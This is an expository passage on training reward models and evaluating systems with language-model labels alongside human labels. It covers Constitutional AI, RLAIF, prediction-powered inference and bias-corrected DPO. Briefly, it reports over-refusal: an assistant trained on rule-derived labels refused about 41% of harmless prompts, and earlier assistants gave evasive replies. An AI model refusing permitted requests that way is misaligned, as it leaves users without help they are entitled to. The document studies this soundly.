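Suppose a developer has 500 human-labelled comparisons of answers to health questions, none of which involves drug interactions. In a new pair, one answer recommends ibuprofen to someone taking warfarin, a blood thinner, although the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. A small reward model trained on the 500 labels has little basis for comparing the two answers, and a hurried rater may not know of the risk. The risk appears many times in a large language model's training data, so that model's label can give the reward model information that the human dataset lacks.

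A labelling model's knowledge from its own training is a serious objection to the claim that its labels add no information. That claim holds only for a developer who already has the model. Many labelling models have learned from earlier preference data, so they also carry traces of other people's choices. How much this outside evidence helps depends on how much of the intended target it covers.

### Constitutional AI

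The AI company Anthropic was early to mix human and model labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained one reward model on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 model-labelled comparisons for harmlessness. The two kinds of label covered different qualities, so neither could be used to correct mistakes in the other.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" produced each harmlessness label by showing a language model a conversation, two possible replies marked (A) and (B), and a written principle. One principle asked for the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The label was the model's probabilities for the two options, rescaled to add up to one. Each comparison used a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, which seemed to make the reward model more robust than using one principle throughout.

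A label of this kind can express uncertainty. Training fits the reward model to the labelled probability just as it fits the proportions in repeated human labels, so a label of 0.6 corresponds to a score difference of 0.41 between the two responses, and a label of 0.99 to a difference of 4.6. When Bai and colleagues had the labelling model reason step by step before answering, it usually gave one option a probability near 1, and assistants trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Restricting the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best.

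Human judgement still influenced the reward model, even though no person labelled the harmlessness comparisons. The researchers wrote the principles and the worked examples that preceded each question. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. For the step-by-step version, the researchers used a labelling model that they had already trained on human helpfulness labels. The model could apply words like "ethical" only because it had been trained on human writing.

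The principles are new information in the strict sense, because the labelling model could not have computed which ones the developers would choose. A short principle can also settle many labels. In Anahtarci's moderation example, two readings of an instruction disagree on a tenth of comments. If the readings are equally likely, a sentence saying how to treat sarcasm supplies one bit about the developers' intention, but settles 100,000 labels across a million comments. Bai and colleagues say that the principles deserve careful study because they contain so few bits. They chose their own ad hoc, and recommend that a wider group of people revise such principles and adapt them to where and how a system will be used.

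Developers can also revise the principles when they see problems in the outputs. Some trained assistants became too harsh, or answered most provocations with stock reassurance that the user was "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory replies seemed to help. People decided they wanted a different tone after reading the outputs, and more labels under the old principles would not have added that information.

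Crowdworkers judged the final assistant less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the label source. The human labels were collected when workers simply chose the more harmless reply, and workers had often chosen evasions such as "I can't answer that". By the time of the final tests, workers were instructed to prefer replies that explained their objections. The responses also differed. The pairs for model labelling came from an assistant already trained on revised, rarely evasive answers, whereas the assistant trained on human labels started from a plain pretrained model.

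### Replacing human labels altogether

In a more direct comparison at Google, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) had PaLM 2 Large, a 2023 language model, relabel pairs that people had already labelled. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback) covered summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The dialogue pairs came from Anthropic-HH.

The labelling prompt consisted of instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the pair of responses and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". The label came from the probabilities the model gave "1" and "2" as the next token. If these are 0.45 and 0.15, rescaling them to sum to 1 gives a label of 0.75 to 0.25. Because the order of the responses affected the label, Lee and colleagues ran the prompt again with the order reversed and averaged the results. On summaries, PaLM 2 Large favoured the same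 position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest PaLM 2 model did so in 56%.

With the best prompts, the model's labels matched human ones on 78.0% of the summary pairs, 69.1% of the helpfulness pairs and 72.1% of the harmlessness pairs. The paper compares the first figure with an estimate that people agree with each other on 73–77% of summaries. However, the 78.0% covers only pairs on which the human labeller was highly confident, which are easier to agree on.

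For each task, Lee and colleagues then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the model labels, and used each to train a small language model. Human evaluators compared the results with those of a baseline trained without reinforcement learning.

| Task | Accuracy of human-label reward model | Accuracy of model-label reward model | Final model, human labels | Final model, model labels |
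|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | Preferred to baseline 73% of the time | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | Preferred to baseline 64% of the time | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% of replies rated harmless | 88% |

The reward models trained on human labels were better at predicting held-out human labels on every task, but the final language models trained with them were no better. Lee and colleagues point out that the held-out labels came from the same source as the human training labels, which favours these reward models. They also found that accuracy was a poor guide to summary quality when they compared two sets of model labels. The labels from the simpler prompt gave the more accurate reward model (77.9% against 74.2%), but evaluators preferred summaries from the language model trained with the other set 59% of the time.

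Two details of the experiment qualify the result. Both kinds of training produced longer summaries than the baseline, and adjusting for length cut one win rate from 73% to 61% and the other from 71% to 59%. The researchers also chose the final version of each language model partly by asking another language model which outputs were better, so a model's judgement influenced even the models trained on human labels.

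Mixing gave no gain when the researchers trained a reward model for summaries on both sets of labels for the same collection of about 92,000 comparisons. The resulting language model beat the baseline 71% of the time, against 74% for human labels alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. With that many human labels, the model labels may have had little to add. The experiment didn't test what they would add to 500 human labels, the case where the objection is most plausible. Model labels were much cheaper, at an estimated $0.06 each against $0.67 for a human label.

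### Whether the labels or the stronger model did the work

Model labels can also produce a gain simply because the labeller is stronger than the model whose answers were used in the first stage of training. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that many training pipelines first taught a model to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then improved it with preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. They reproduced this with several open models, using a method that learns directly from comparisons without a separate reward model. The GPT-4 labels typically raised the win rate on a standard set of 805 instructions by more than ten percentage points. But training the models to imitate GPT-4's answers to the same prompts, without preference labels, worked as well or better. When the first stage used GPT-4's answers,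 adding the labels improved results little or not at all.

This fits the view that a labelling model passes on real knowledge, but it suggests that labels pass on little of it. A choice between two responses conveys at most one bit, whereas a full answer contains hundreds of words of good writing. Labels can also only rank the responses being compared. In a simulation with 100 possible responses, Sharma and colleagues set a weak student's responses around the 40th percentile of quality and a teacher's around the 80th. The student ended up worse than one that copied the teacher, even after training on 500,000 correctly labelled pairs of its own responses.

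The explanation doesn't cover every case. Lee and colleagues also trained a small PaLM 2 model for helpful dialogue, using the same version of the model they started from to score its answers from 1 to 10. Human evaluators preferred the trained model to the original 66% of the time, although no stronger model had supplied the scores. The model could apparently recognise better answers more reliably than it produced them, so training on its scores helped it use knowledge it already had.

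Sharma and colleagues used the same model to label the training pairs and to judge the final answers. Their results therefore measure how closely the answers match GPT-4's or Claude's preferences, and they had no human labels for comparison. Developers have since replaced all the labelling models in these three early studies, so the reported agreement rates and prices are out of date. It is still unclear what the newer models' labels pass on to the models trained on them.

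### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative recent test. Gemini 3 Flash labelled 155,577 comparisons from Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. Its labels matched the human votes 68.1% of the time, slightly below PaLM 2's rates on dialogue, although Gemini 3 Flash is a far more capable model. The datasets differ too much for the figures to measure progress, but they suggest that much of the remaining disagreement comes from voters' tastes and mistakes, which a more capable labeller cannot remove.

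Driss and colleagues then trained small reward models on 45,000 human labels, on 110,000 Gemini labels for other pairs, or on both. They tested the models on 547 held-out human comparisons of answers to expert-level prompts. When every label counted equally, training on the human labels alone gave the lowest log loss. The mixture did better than the Gemini labels alone, which did poorly.

The result changed when they weighted each training comparison separately. They learned the weights from an anchor set, a small collection of 3,000 comparisons with trusted human labels, by increasing the weight of examples that improved predictions on it. With these weights, the Gemini labels came much closer to the human labels in performance, and the mixture performed best. The labelling model therefore held useful knowledge, but the reward model could benefit from it fully only with further human evidence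 about which labels to trust. The weighted mixture also contained more than three times as many pairs as the human set, so some of its advantage may come from the variety of prompts and responses.

The test favoured human labels in one respect, since its answers came from Arena voters as well. The choice of log loss may also have penalised the Gemini labels. Suppose a reward model agrees with voters on 68% of pairs but is always 90% confident. Its average loss is

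−0.68 ln 0.9 − 0.32 ln 0.1 = 0.81,

which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by calling every pair a coin flip. With a confidence of 68%, the same verdicts would give a loss of 0.63. A labelling model that returns one firm choice per pair hides how divided people are, so part of its poor showing could reflect excessive confidence and not worse rankings.

Human labels can also be irrelevant to the target. Driss and colleagues trained a reward model on all 155,577 Arena votes and tested it on science, mathematics and coding comparisons that were labelled by specialists or selected for correctness. The loss was 0.663, barely better than guessing. Weights learned from 6,796 comparisons of the same kind as the test set lowered it to 0.557. The votes recorded ordinary users' preferences, and much of what the reward model needed for the specialised target was information about which votes were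 relevant to it.

How a developer asks for a label affects how much of the labelling model's knowledge the label reflects. On the same three kinds of task that Lee and colleagues used, *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) found that having a model score each response separately, then comparing the scores, matched human labels more often than asking it to choose between them. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* reports that model judges are hard to calibrate and sensitive to the wording of their scoring instructions. Developers can therefore use the wording to convey their intentions, but accidental phrasing can also shift the labels.

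### What the labelling model could not have learned

A labelling model's stored knowledge stops growing when its training ends, so it needs the prompt or some other new observation to reflect anything the developers decide later. What it learned in training is more useful for applying standards that most people share than for predicting one developer's particular wishes, because its training data contains far more evidence about those shared standards.

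For shared standards, the exact instructions often make little difference. Lee and colleagues' detailed instructions raised agreement with people on summaries only from 76.1% to 77.4%, and lowered it slightly on helpfulness. Adding worked examples helped on harmlessness but not on the other two tasks. When Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles used to revise harmful answers, the harmlessness scores hardly changed. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) gave a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model instructions as general as "best for humanity". The model wrote its own answer, criticised the other answers by comparing them with it, and then chose between them. Training on its labels improved results on standard benchmarks. The phrase contains almost no information about any particular developer, so nearly all the content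 of the labels must have come from the model's training.

A labelling model needs more than general knowledge to apply a specific policy. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) keeps the policy separate from that knowledge. A Llama model fills in ten attributes of a prompt and response, such as the topic, whether the user wants explicit steps and whether the response is a refusal. Eight hand-written rules then turn the attributes into a verdict. One rule treats refusing to explain how to do something on a sensitive topic as justified. A second treats a refusal on the same topic as unjustified if the question has an educational, historical or fictional framing and does not ask for a method. A developer with a stricter policy could change the second rule and recompute all the labels without running the model again.

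In this design, the model uses what it learned in training to recognise a request for a method, and the rules specify how the developer wants such requests handled. Neither guarantees a good result. A language model trained on 465 of these comparisons refused about 85% of 655 toxic prompts, but also about 41% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones. The cause could be the rules, the attributes or the small number of training pairs. The rules make the labels easy to inspect, but someone still has to check that the model assigned the attributes correctly.

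Local preferences are harder to write down. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues) proves that a single Bradley–Terry reward model has some error it cannot remove when its raters belong to groups with different preferences. For example, if 70% of users always prefer response 1 and 30% always prefer response 2, the best single prediction is a 70% chance that a user prefers response 1, which gives a log loss of 0.61 however many labels the developer collects. A reward model given each user's group could bring the loss to zero. A labelling model that sees only the two responses has the same problem. Describing the group in the prompt may help if the model has learned what such people prefer, but a small community may have produced little writing for it to learn from.

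### Harm labels and preferences in SafeSora

If the reply is right, model labels should match people's better on shared standards than on subjective preferences. *SAFESORA* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that pattern in a dataset of AI-generated videos. Crowdworkers labelled each video, together with its prompt, for 12 kinds of harm, such as violence or child abuse. They also compared pairs of videos for helpfulness and for harmlessness, following their own understanding of those words. GPT-4o's labels matched theirs closely on the kinds of harm but poorly on the preferences.

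The result is weaker evidence than it looks because GPT-4o could not watch the videos and saw at most ten still images in total. A single image is often enough to identify gore, but not to show whether a person's movements look natural or how much happens in a scene. Agreement was lower on qualities that depend on time, which suggests that missing input was part of the problem. However, showing more images didn't help, and agreement on preferences moved towards the 50% expected from guessing.

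Chance agreement also differs between the two tasks. In the full dataset, 76.29% of the videos have no harm label, so a labeller that called everything safe would agree with people on about three quarters of videos. It would agree even more often on most individual harm categories, because each is rare. On a two-way preference, random guessing would agree with people about 50% of the time. If the evaluation set had a similar mix, part of the gap between harm labels and preferences would appear even for a labeller with no knowledge of either.

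Dai and colleagues concluded only that it was too early to replace human annotators for video preferences. Newer models accept video directly, so researchers could now repeat the comparison with the full input and correct the agreement on harm labels for chance. If the gap remained, it would be much better evidence that the labelling model had not learned these people's preferences.

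## How model labels reduce the variance of an estimate

A systematically biased labelling model can still reduce the number of human labels a developer needs, as long as people have labelled some of the same comparisons. The reduction is easiest to calculate when estimating how often people prefer one system's responses to another's, which is a simpler task than training a reward model.

### Correcting an average

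Suppose people label 500 comparisons between systems A and B, drawn at random from a large collection, and choose A in 54% of them. The standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so A's lead could be due to chance. A model then labels the same 500 comparisons (the anchor set) and 100,000 others from the collection. It chooses A in 61% of the anchor set and 60% of the other 100,000.

Prediction-powered inference, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines these figures in three steps. The developer averages the model labels over the large set (60%), measures the average gap between human and model labels on the anchor set (54 − 61 = −7 points), and adds the gap to the average. The result is 53%. Write h for a human label (1 for A, 0 for B), m for the model's label on the same comparison, n for the size of the anchor set and N for the number of other comparisons.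 The estimate is then

(average of m over the N comparisons) + (average of h − m over the n anchor comparisons).

The corrected estimate's expected value is E(m) + E(h) − E(m) = E(h), the rate at which people choose A. A model that favours A too often raises both averages of m by the same amount, so its bias cancels, however large it is. This requires the anchor set to be a random sample of the collection. The correction also moves the estimate only towards what the anchor raters would say. If an assertive tone sways them, the corrected estimate will have the same bias, and if they saw the model's verdict before choosing, the gap between their choices and the model's will understate the model's bias.

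Rearranging the formula shows where the gain comes from:

estimate = h̄ + λ(m̄_N − m̄_n), with λ = 1.

Here h̄ is the average human label, and m̄_n and m̄_N are the average model labels on the anchor set and on the rest. An anchor set may by chance contain too many comparisons that A wins, and the model labels can help detect this. In the example, they favour A slightly more often on the anchor set than elsewhere, so the estimate drops from 54% to 53%.

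If the model labels follow the human ones only loosely, moving the full distance adds more noise than it removes. In *PPI++* (2023), Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic therefore made λ an adjustable weight. At λ = 0 the developer ignores the model. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, because the two model averages have the same expected value. Its variance is

Var(h)/n − 2λ Cov(h, m)/n + λ² Var(m)(1/n + 1/N).

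The first term is the variance from human labels alone, the second is the reduction, and the third is the noise that the model labels add. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the weight that minimises the total,

λ* = Cov(h, m) / [(1 + n/N) Var(m)],

and with this weight the variance becomes

(Var(h)/n) × [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)],

where ρ is the correlation between human and model labels. This is never larger than the variance from human labels alone. The original method with λ = 1 has no such guarantee. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) shows that it does worse than human labels alone when Var(m) is more than twice Cov(h, m). If the two kinds of label are equally variable, that means whenever ρ is below 0.5.

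In practice, developers have to estimate λ* from the anchor set, which introduces a small bias. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) found this bias negligible in repeated samples from real preference data.

### The most that unlimited model labels can add

As N grows, n/N shrinks to zero and the variance approaches (1 − ρ²)Var(h)/n. A developer would need n/(1 − ρ²) human labels to get the same variance without a model, so model labels multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²). They therefore reduce the number of human labels needed for a given precision by at most a fraction ρ².

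| Correlation ρ | Value of each human label | What 500 human labels are worth | Human labels saved | Agreement rate, if both kinds of label split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 667 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 980 | 49% | 85% |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 2,632 | 81% | 95% |

At ρ = 0.7, the standard error in the example falls from 2.2 points to 1.6. Most of the gain comes from the first 5,000 model labels, which make each of the 500 human labels equivalent to 1.80 human labels used alone. With 50,000 model labels, that figure rises to 1.94. A million more would add almost nothing, because the remaining uncertainty is about the gap between human and model labels, and only human labels provide evidence about that gap.

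When labels take two values and the developer treats the labelling model as a black box, the ceiling applies to every unbiased method that uses the same random samples. Dorner and colleagues prove that no such method can have a lower variance than this estimator, using the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates.

Random error in the human labels also limits how much model labels can reduce the variance. If Lv and colleagues' experts disagreed only because of independent mistakes, even a model that always picked the better report would match just 83% of their labels. With evenly split labels, that gives a correlation of 0.65, so each human label would be worth at most 1.75 human labels used alone.

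### When the judge is no more accurate than the system

Developers most want help when they evaluate a new system that may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues prove a stricter limit for this case. Let b be the share of the system's outputs that people score as good, and let a be the rate at which the judge's scores match theirs. If a is at least 0.5 and no greater than b, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge's scores can at most double the effective number of human labels.

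On a test with two possible answers per question, b is the system's accuracy and a is the judge's, so the theorem's condition holds for any judge that is no more accurate than the system.

Their main proof searches all the permitted combinations of error rates for the highest correlation. A second proof, which also covers judges that give probabilities, makes the reason clearer. Replace each judge label with r, the probability that the output is good given that label. After seeing the label, the developer still faces a variance of r(1 − r). Someone who guessed "good" with probability r would be wrong with probability 2r(1 − r), exactly twice as much. If E is the average of this error rate, the remaining variance is E/2. The variance before seeing the judge's labels was b(1 − b), so

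1 − ρ² = E / [2b(1 − b)].

If a judge errs at least as often as the system, E is at least 1 − b. Then 1 − ρ² ≥ 1/(2b), so each human label is worth at most 2b labels, which cannot exceed two. For a system that is right 80% of the time, the limit is 1.6. The developer needs to count the system's failures, and this judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are failures.

The limit rises gradually as the judge improves. If the judge makes at least half as many mistakes as the system, each human label is worth at most four. The limit falls to 1.125 if the system correctly answers every question the judge does, and others too. Without correction, ranking systems by their agreement with such a judge could even reverse their order. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 two-choice questions right. One system gets those 80 and 10 others right, so it agrees with the judge on 90 questions, including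 the 10 that both get wrong. A better system gets the same 80 and 15 others right, but agrees with the judge on only 85.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by replacing the answer key with a judge's own answers. Each human label was worth less than two human labels used alone, and often much less, except when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its firm answers helped, but with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, each human label was still worth less than two for Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. It was worth slightly more than two for Llama 3 70B, which was about five points less accurate than the judge.

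They also used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended prompts on which experts had compared six chatbots. With GPT-4 as the judge, the value came close to two for some chatbots but never reached it. The theorem does not always explain this result. For a system that beats its rivals 54% of the time, b = 0.54, so the theorem applies only if the judge agrees with people at most 54% of the time. Any useful judge agrees with people more often, so only the correlation ceiling applies to evenly matched systems.

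### Why agreement rates mislead

A labelling model that often agrees with people doesn't necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed, though developers usually justify such models by their agreement rate. Suppose people approve 90% of a system's answers, and a judge model approves a random 90% without reading them. The two agree on 82% of answers (0.9² + 0.1²), and the judge's average score is exactly right. But its labels are uncorrelated with the human ones, so the developer needs as many human labels as before. The developer can't rely on the judge's average instead, because only human labels could show that it is correct. Dorner and colleagues show that such a case exists for every agreement rate of at least 50% but below 100%.

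A judge's rate of agreement with people is also a poor guide to its bias. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of items can overstate or understate a system's score by as much as 10 points. If it overstates one system's score and understates another's, it can reverse their order even when they are almost 20 points apart. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) treats comparing models as more fragile than scoring one, because a correction that suits one model may not suit the other.

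Low agreement can be harmless if the errors are random. In one of Dorner and colleagues' simulations, a judge gave the right MMLU answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random. It still ranked the systems almost perfectly, because random errors average out over thousands of questions.

Agreement is most misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Averaging two agreement rates, one for outputs that people approved and one for those they rejected, removes much of the problem, since the careless judge above would score only 50%. When the human and model labels each split evenly between the two verdicts, the correlation ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one. Even then, an agreement rate that sounds respectable reduces the variance only a little. Gemini 3 Flash matched 68.1% of the Arena votes in Driss and colleagues' data. If both sets of labels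 split about evenly, ρ is 0.36 and the variance falls by 13%.

### Ways past the factor of two

Dorner and colleagues allow several exceptions to their factor-of-two limit. It may not hold if judging is much easier than the task itself, or if there is enough data to train a specialised judge. The proofs also assume that people label a simple random sample, so a more carefully chosen sample might do better. Finally, developers often evaluate systems that are weaker than the best judge, and the limit does not apply to these.

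Zhou and colleagues tested specialised judges on preferences. They calculated ρ² separately for each pair of chatbots with at least 100 human labels, then averaged the results. GPT-4 would have saved 12.2% of human labels on Chatbot Arena and 11.9% on MT-Bench. A reward model with 8 billion parameters would have saved 8.3% and 7.5%, rising to 24.8% and 12.6% after further training on human votes about other chatbots. People had already cast those votes, but a developer without such votes would have to collect them to get the extra saving.

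GPT-4's saving of about 12% on MT-Bench is much smaller than the best results that Dorner and colleagues obtained with the same judge and benchmark. Two differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Dorner and colleagues dropped ties and took the majority of the experts' votes, which removes close comparisons and mistakes. They also pooled each chatbot's comparisons with all its opponents. People's and GPT-4's judgments both reflect how weak an opponent is, which raises the correlation between them without helping to distinguish two chatbots of similar quality.

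A similar distinction matters for systems that people score one output at a time. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that when a developer compares two translation systems, the share of human labels a metric saves depends on the difference between the two systems' scores on the same input. The share is roughly the squared correlation between the human and automatic differences. A metric that mainly recognises easy sentences can correlate well with human scores for each system, but the effect of easiness cancels when one system's score is subtracted from the other's. Because the correlation is squared, its sign doesn't matter, so even a metric that tends to prefer the worse translation can save labels once the developer has measured how it relates to human scores.

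On six translation datasets, the corrected estimates were consistently more precise than estimates from human scores alone. The uncorrected scores of one language-model judge gave very narrow 95% confidence intervals, which contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time. However, in simulations with few human scores, the standard significance test for the corrected estimate could too often indicate a difference where none existed. A permutation test, which does not assume a bell curve, was more reliable but less sensitive.

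### Better samples, more judges and some bias

A developer can also use model scores to choose which comparisons people label. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted comparisons into ten bins by a judge model's score, had people label the same proportion of each bin, and averaged the human labels. This prevents the sample from containing too many of one system's likely wins by chance, the kind of imbalance that prediction-powered inference corrects after labelling.

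They tested both approaches on three collections of human preferences, with Mistral and Qwen models as judges and human labels for a quarter of each collection. Sorting into bins before sampling lowered the expected squared error of the win rate by 7% to 38%, and correcting an unsorted sample lowered it by 5% to 38%. After sorting, the best possible linear correction removed only another 1% to 3.5%, because both methods use the same information in the judge's scores.

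The gains from sorting were smallest on Chatbot Arena, at 7% to 14%, and largest on HelpSteer3, at 30% to 38%. Random error in the human labels may explain part of this difference. An Arena label is one visitor's vote, while a HelpSteer3 label combines several judgements that its creators selected for agreement, so a judge is more likely to predict the HelpSteer3 label correctly. But each HelpSteer3 label requires several judgements, so the larger percentage gain may not save more money for the same effort.

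Liu and colleagues also evaluated 19 question-answering systems on whether the evidence they cited supported their answers. Using bins cut the error by more than half for several systems, and by almost two-thirds for one. This may be the first exception, since checking whether a passage supports an answer is plausibly easier than finding the passage and writing the answer. In most preference labelling, the judge must instead predict a person's taste.

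Adding more judges helps much less. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models answer language questions that many people had already answered, and compared the spread of the models' and people's answers on each question. The panel of 32 was as accurate as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, depending on the task. They estimated that an unlimited number of similar models would match only 2.4 to 4.0 people, because the models make many of the same mistakes.

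The ceiling also applies only to unbiased estimates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a system's failure rate together with the judge's rates of correct and false alarms, restricting the judge's rates to ranges that the anchor set makes plausible. This can introduce some bias, but it prevents wild estimates of the judge's errors when the anchor set is small. The expected squared error was up to about 9% lower than with standard methods, and up to about 30% lower when the items were also divided by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest with few human labels, where a small bias adds less error than the lower variance removes.

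An older correction estimates how often the judge recognises good and bad outputs, then uses those rates to adjust the judge's average score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compares this correction with simply averaging the human labels, and finds that the correction gives a lower variance only for some combinations of judge accuracy and system accuracy. A developer with only a few hundred human labels therefore has to check whether using a judge is worthwhile.

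### From an average to a reward function

Some of these results apply directly to fitting a Bradley–Terry model. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) apply the correction to a public leaderboard, where each system has one Bradley–Terry score. They give each pair of systems its own λ, so they can rely on the judge where it predicts votes well and ignore it elsewhere. They also account for the way such leaderboards choose pairs partly based on earlier votes.

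In their synthetic experiments, the method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision, because the website could show expensive comparisons less often, though it still had to show them sometimes. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the chance of asking people about some pair shrinks to zero while votes on it remain unpredictable, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can keep improving at the usual speed. This result would not apply if a judge reproduced every vote exactly, but people's choices vary too much for any judge to do so.

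The correction also works for models with more parameters, because a training loss is an average over comparisons. The developer takes the loss on the human labels and adds λ times the loss on model labels in the large set minus the loss on model labels in the anchor set, with λ multiplying the whole difference. *PPI++* shows that the result has the correct expected value for any fixed λ. *Semi-Supervised Learning via Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference for Wireless Systems* (2024) describes the same loss for training predictors, and the next section covers its use in reward modelling.

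Individual labels can be wrong even when their average is correct, which matters because a reward model has to score individual responses. Suppose a labelling model chooses the longer answer 10 percentage points more often than people do on medical questions and 10 points less often on coding questions. If the two topics are equally common, the average gap is zero and the estimate of how often people prefer longer answers needs no correction, but a reward model trained on the labels would still learn both errors.

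Measuring the gap separately for each topic leaves few anchor labels per topic. With 50 topics, 500 human labels provide only 10 each. Even if ρ is 0.7 and the labels split evenly, the gap for one topic has a standard error of about 12 points, which is larger than the bias the developer is looking for. The developer must either collect more human labels or assume that the model makes similar errors on similar topics.

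The ceiling of 1/(1 − ρ²) doesn't apply to reward models either. It is for estimating one average over a collection that the anchor set represents, whereas a reward model must also score prompts unlike any that people have labelled. For the question about ibuprofen and warfarin, a model label may be the reward model's only evidence of the danger, and its value there could be far more than double that of the existing human labels. But if the anchor set has no questions about drug interactions, the developer can't use it to measure the model's bias on them.

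## Training on both kinds of label with a correction for bias

The simplest way to train on both kinds of label is to merge them into one dataset and treat them alike. Whether this helps depends mainly on how biased the labelling model is and how many human labels the developer already has.

### Pooling without a correction

The calculation is easiest for a single average, such as how often people prefer the longer answer. Suppose the human labels give an estimate with variance v, and the model has labelled so many comparisons that its own estimate has no random error left, only a bias b. If the developer puts weight w on the model's estimate and 1 − w on the human one, the expected squared error is

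(1 − w)²v + w²b²,

which is smallest when w = v/(v + b²). With n human labels that split about evenly, v is 0.25/n. If the bias is 5 percentage points (b = 0.05), the model's estimate deserves half the weight when there are 100 human labels and about 1% when there are 10,000.

At the best weight, a model estimate with bias b reduces the error exactly as much as 0.25/b² extra human labels would. For a bias of 5 percentage points (b = 0.05), that is 100 labels. Adding 100 labels doubles a set of 100 but hardly matters in a set of 10,000, so uncorrected model labels lose their value as human data grows.

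Ordinary training on the merged datasets counts every label equally, which does not give the model's estimate the best weight. With 10,000 human labels and 100,000 model labels, the model's estimate gets 91% of the weight. The typical error is then about 4.5 points, compared with 0.5 for the human labels alone.

This fits the results of Driss and colleagues, whose reward model did no better when they added 110,000 Gemini labels to 45,000 human ones without weights. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *DeDPO* when training image generators. They kept a fixed set of about 1,200 human-labelled image pairs and added increasing numbers of model-labelled pairs. With the human labels alone, the score on PickScore, an automatic measure that predicts which images people would choose, was 21.76. It peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 added pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000.

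Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared the two sources by cost. They priced a human comparison at $1.30 and a synthetic one at one or two cents, and trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For the synthetic data, one model wrote the conversations and responses, and another chose between the responses by a majority of 32 votes. On helpfulness, most of the improvement from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars, and one model's win rate fell from 87.6% at a smaller budget to 79.4% at $1,000. Human comparisons helped little at these budgets, but the models kept improving as more were added, and with 10,000 of them, two of the three models beat their best synthetic result. On summaries, the human data never caught up with the synthetic data.

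They also tried mixtures costing $13,000, with 95% to 99% of the money going to human data. For one model's summaries, these mixtures contained at least 9,500 human comparisons, yet the win rate was only 52–56%, compared with 59% for 10,000 human comparisons alone and 72% for synthetic data alone. Label bias cannot explain why the mixtures did worse than either source alone, because the formula above never gives a mixture a larger error than the worse of its two sources. The datasets also differed in their prompts and writing style, and a model trained on both may learn neither style well. A language model judged the outputs, and this could have favoured the synthetic data.

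With an anchor set, a developer can estimate the bias and subtract it instead of choosing a weight.

### Direct preference optimisation

Much of the work on such corrections uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023 that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO relies on the first section's relation between scores and odds, in which a score difference of Δr multiplies the relative odds of two responses by exp(Δr/β), with β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Turned round, this relation gives the score difference that a change in the odds implies:

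r1 − r2 = β[log(π(y1)/π₀(y1)) − log(π(y2)/π₀(y2))].

Here π(y) is the probability that the current model writes response y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model does. DPO puts the implied score difference into the Bradley–Terry log loss and trains the language model to reduce that loss. For example, suppose training has doubled the probability of response 1 and halved that of response 2. With β = 0.1, the implied score difference is 0.14, so the predicted probability that a rater chooses response 1 is about 53%. The language model therefore also acts as a reward model, and label errors distort its implied scores as they would a separate reward model's.

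### Subtracting the error from the loss

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, add a correction to this loss and call the method Debiased DPO. Write ℓ(m) for the log loss on a pair with the model's label and ℓ(h) for the loss with the human label. Debiased DPO minimises

(average of ℓ(m) over the large set) − (average of u[ℓ(m) − ℓ(h)] over the anchor set).

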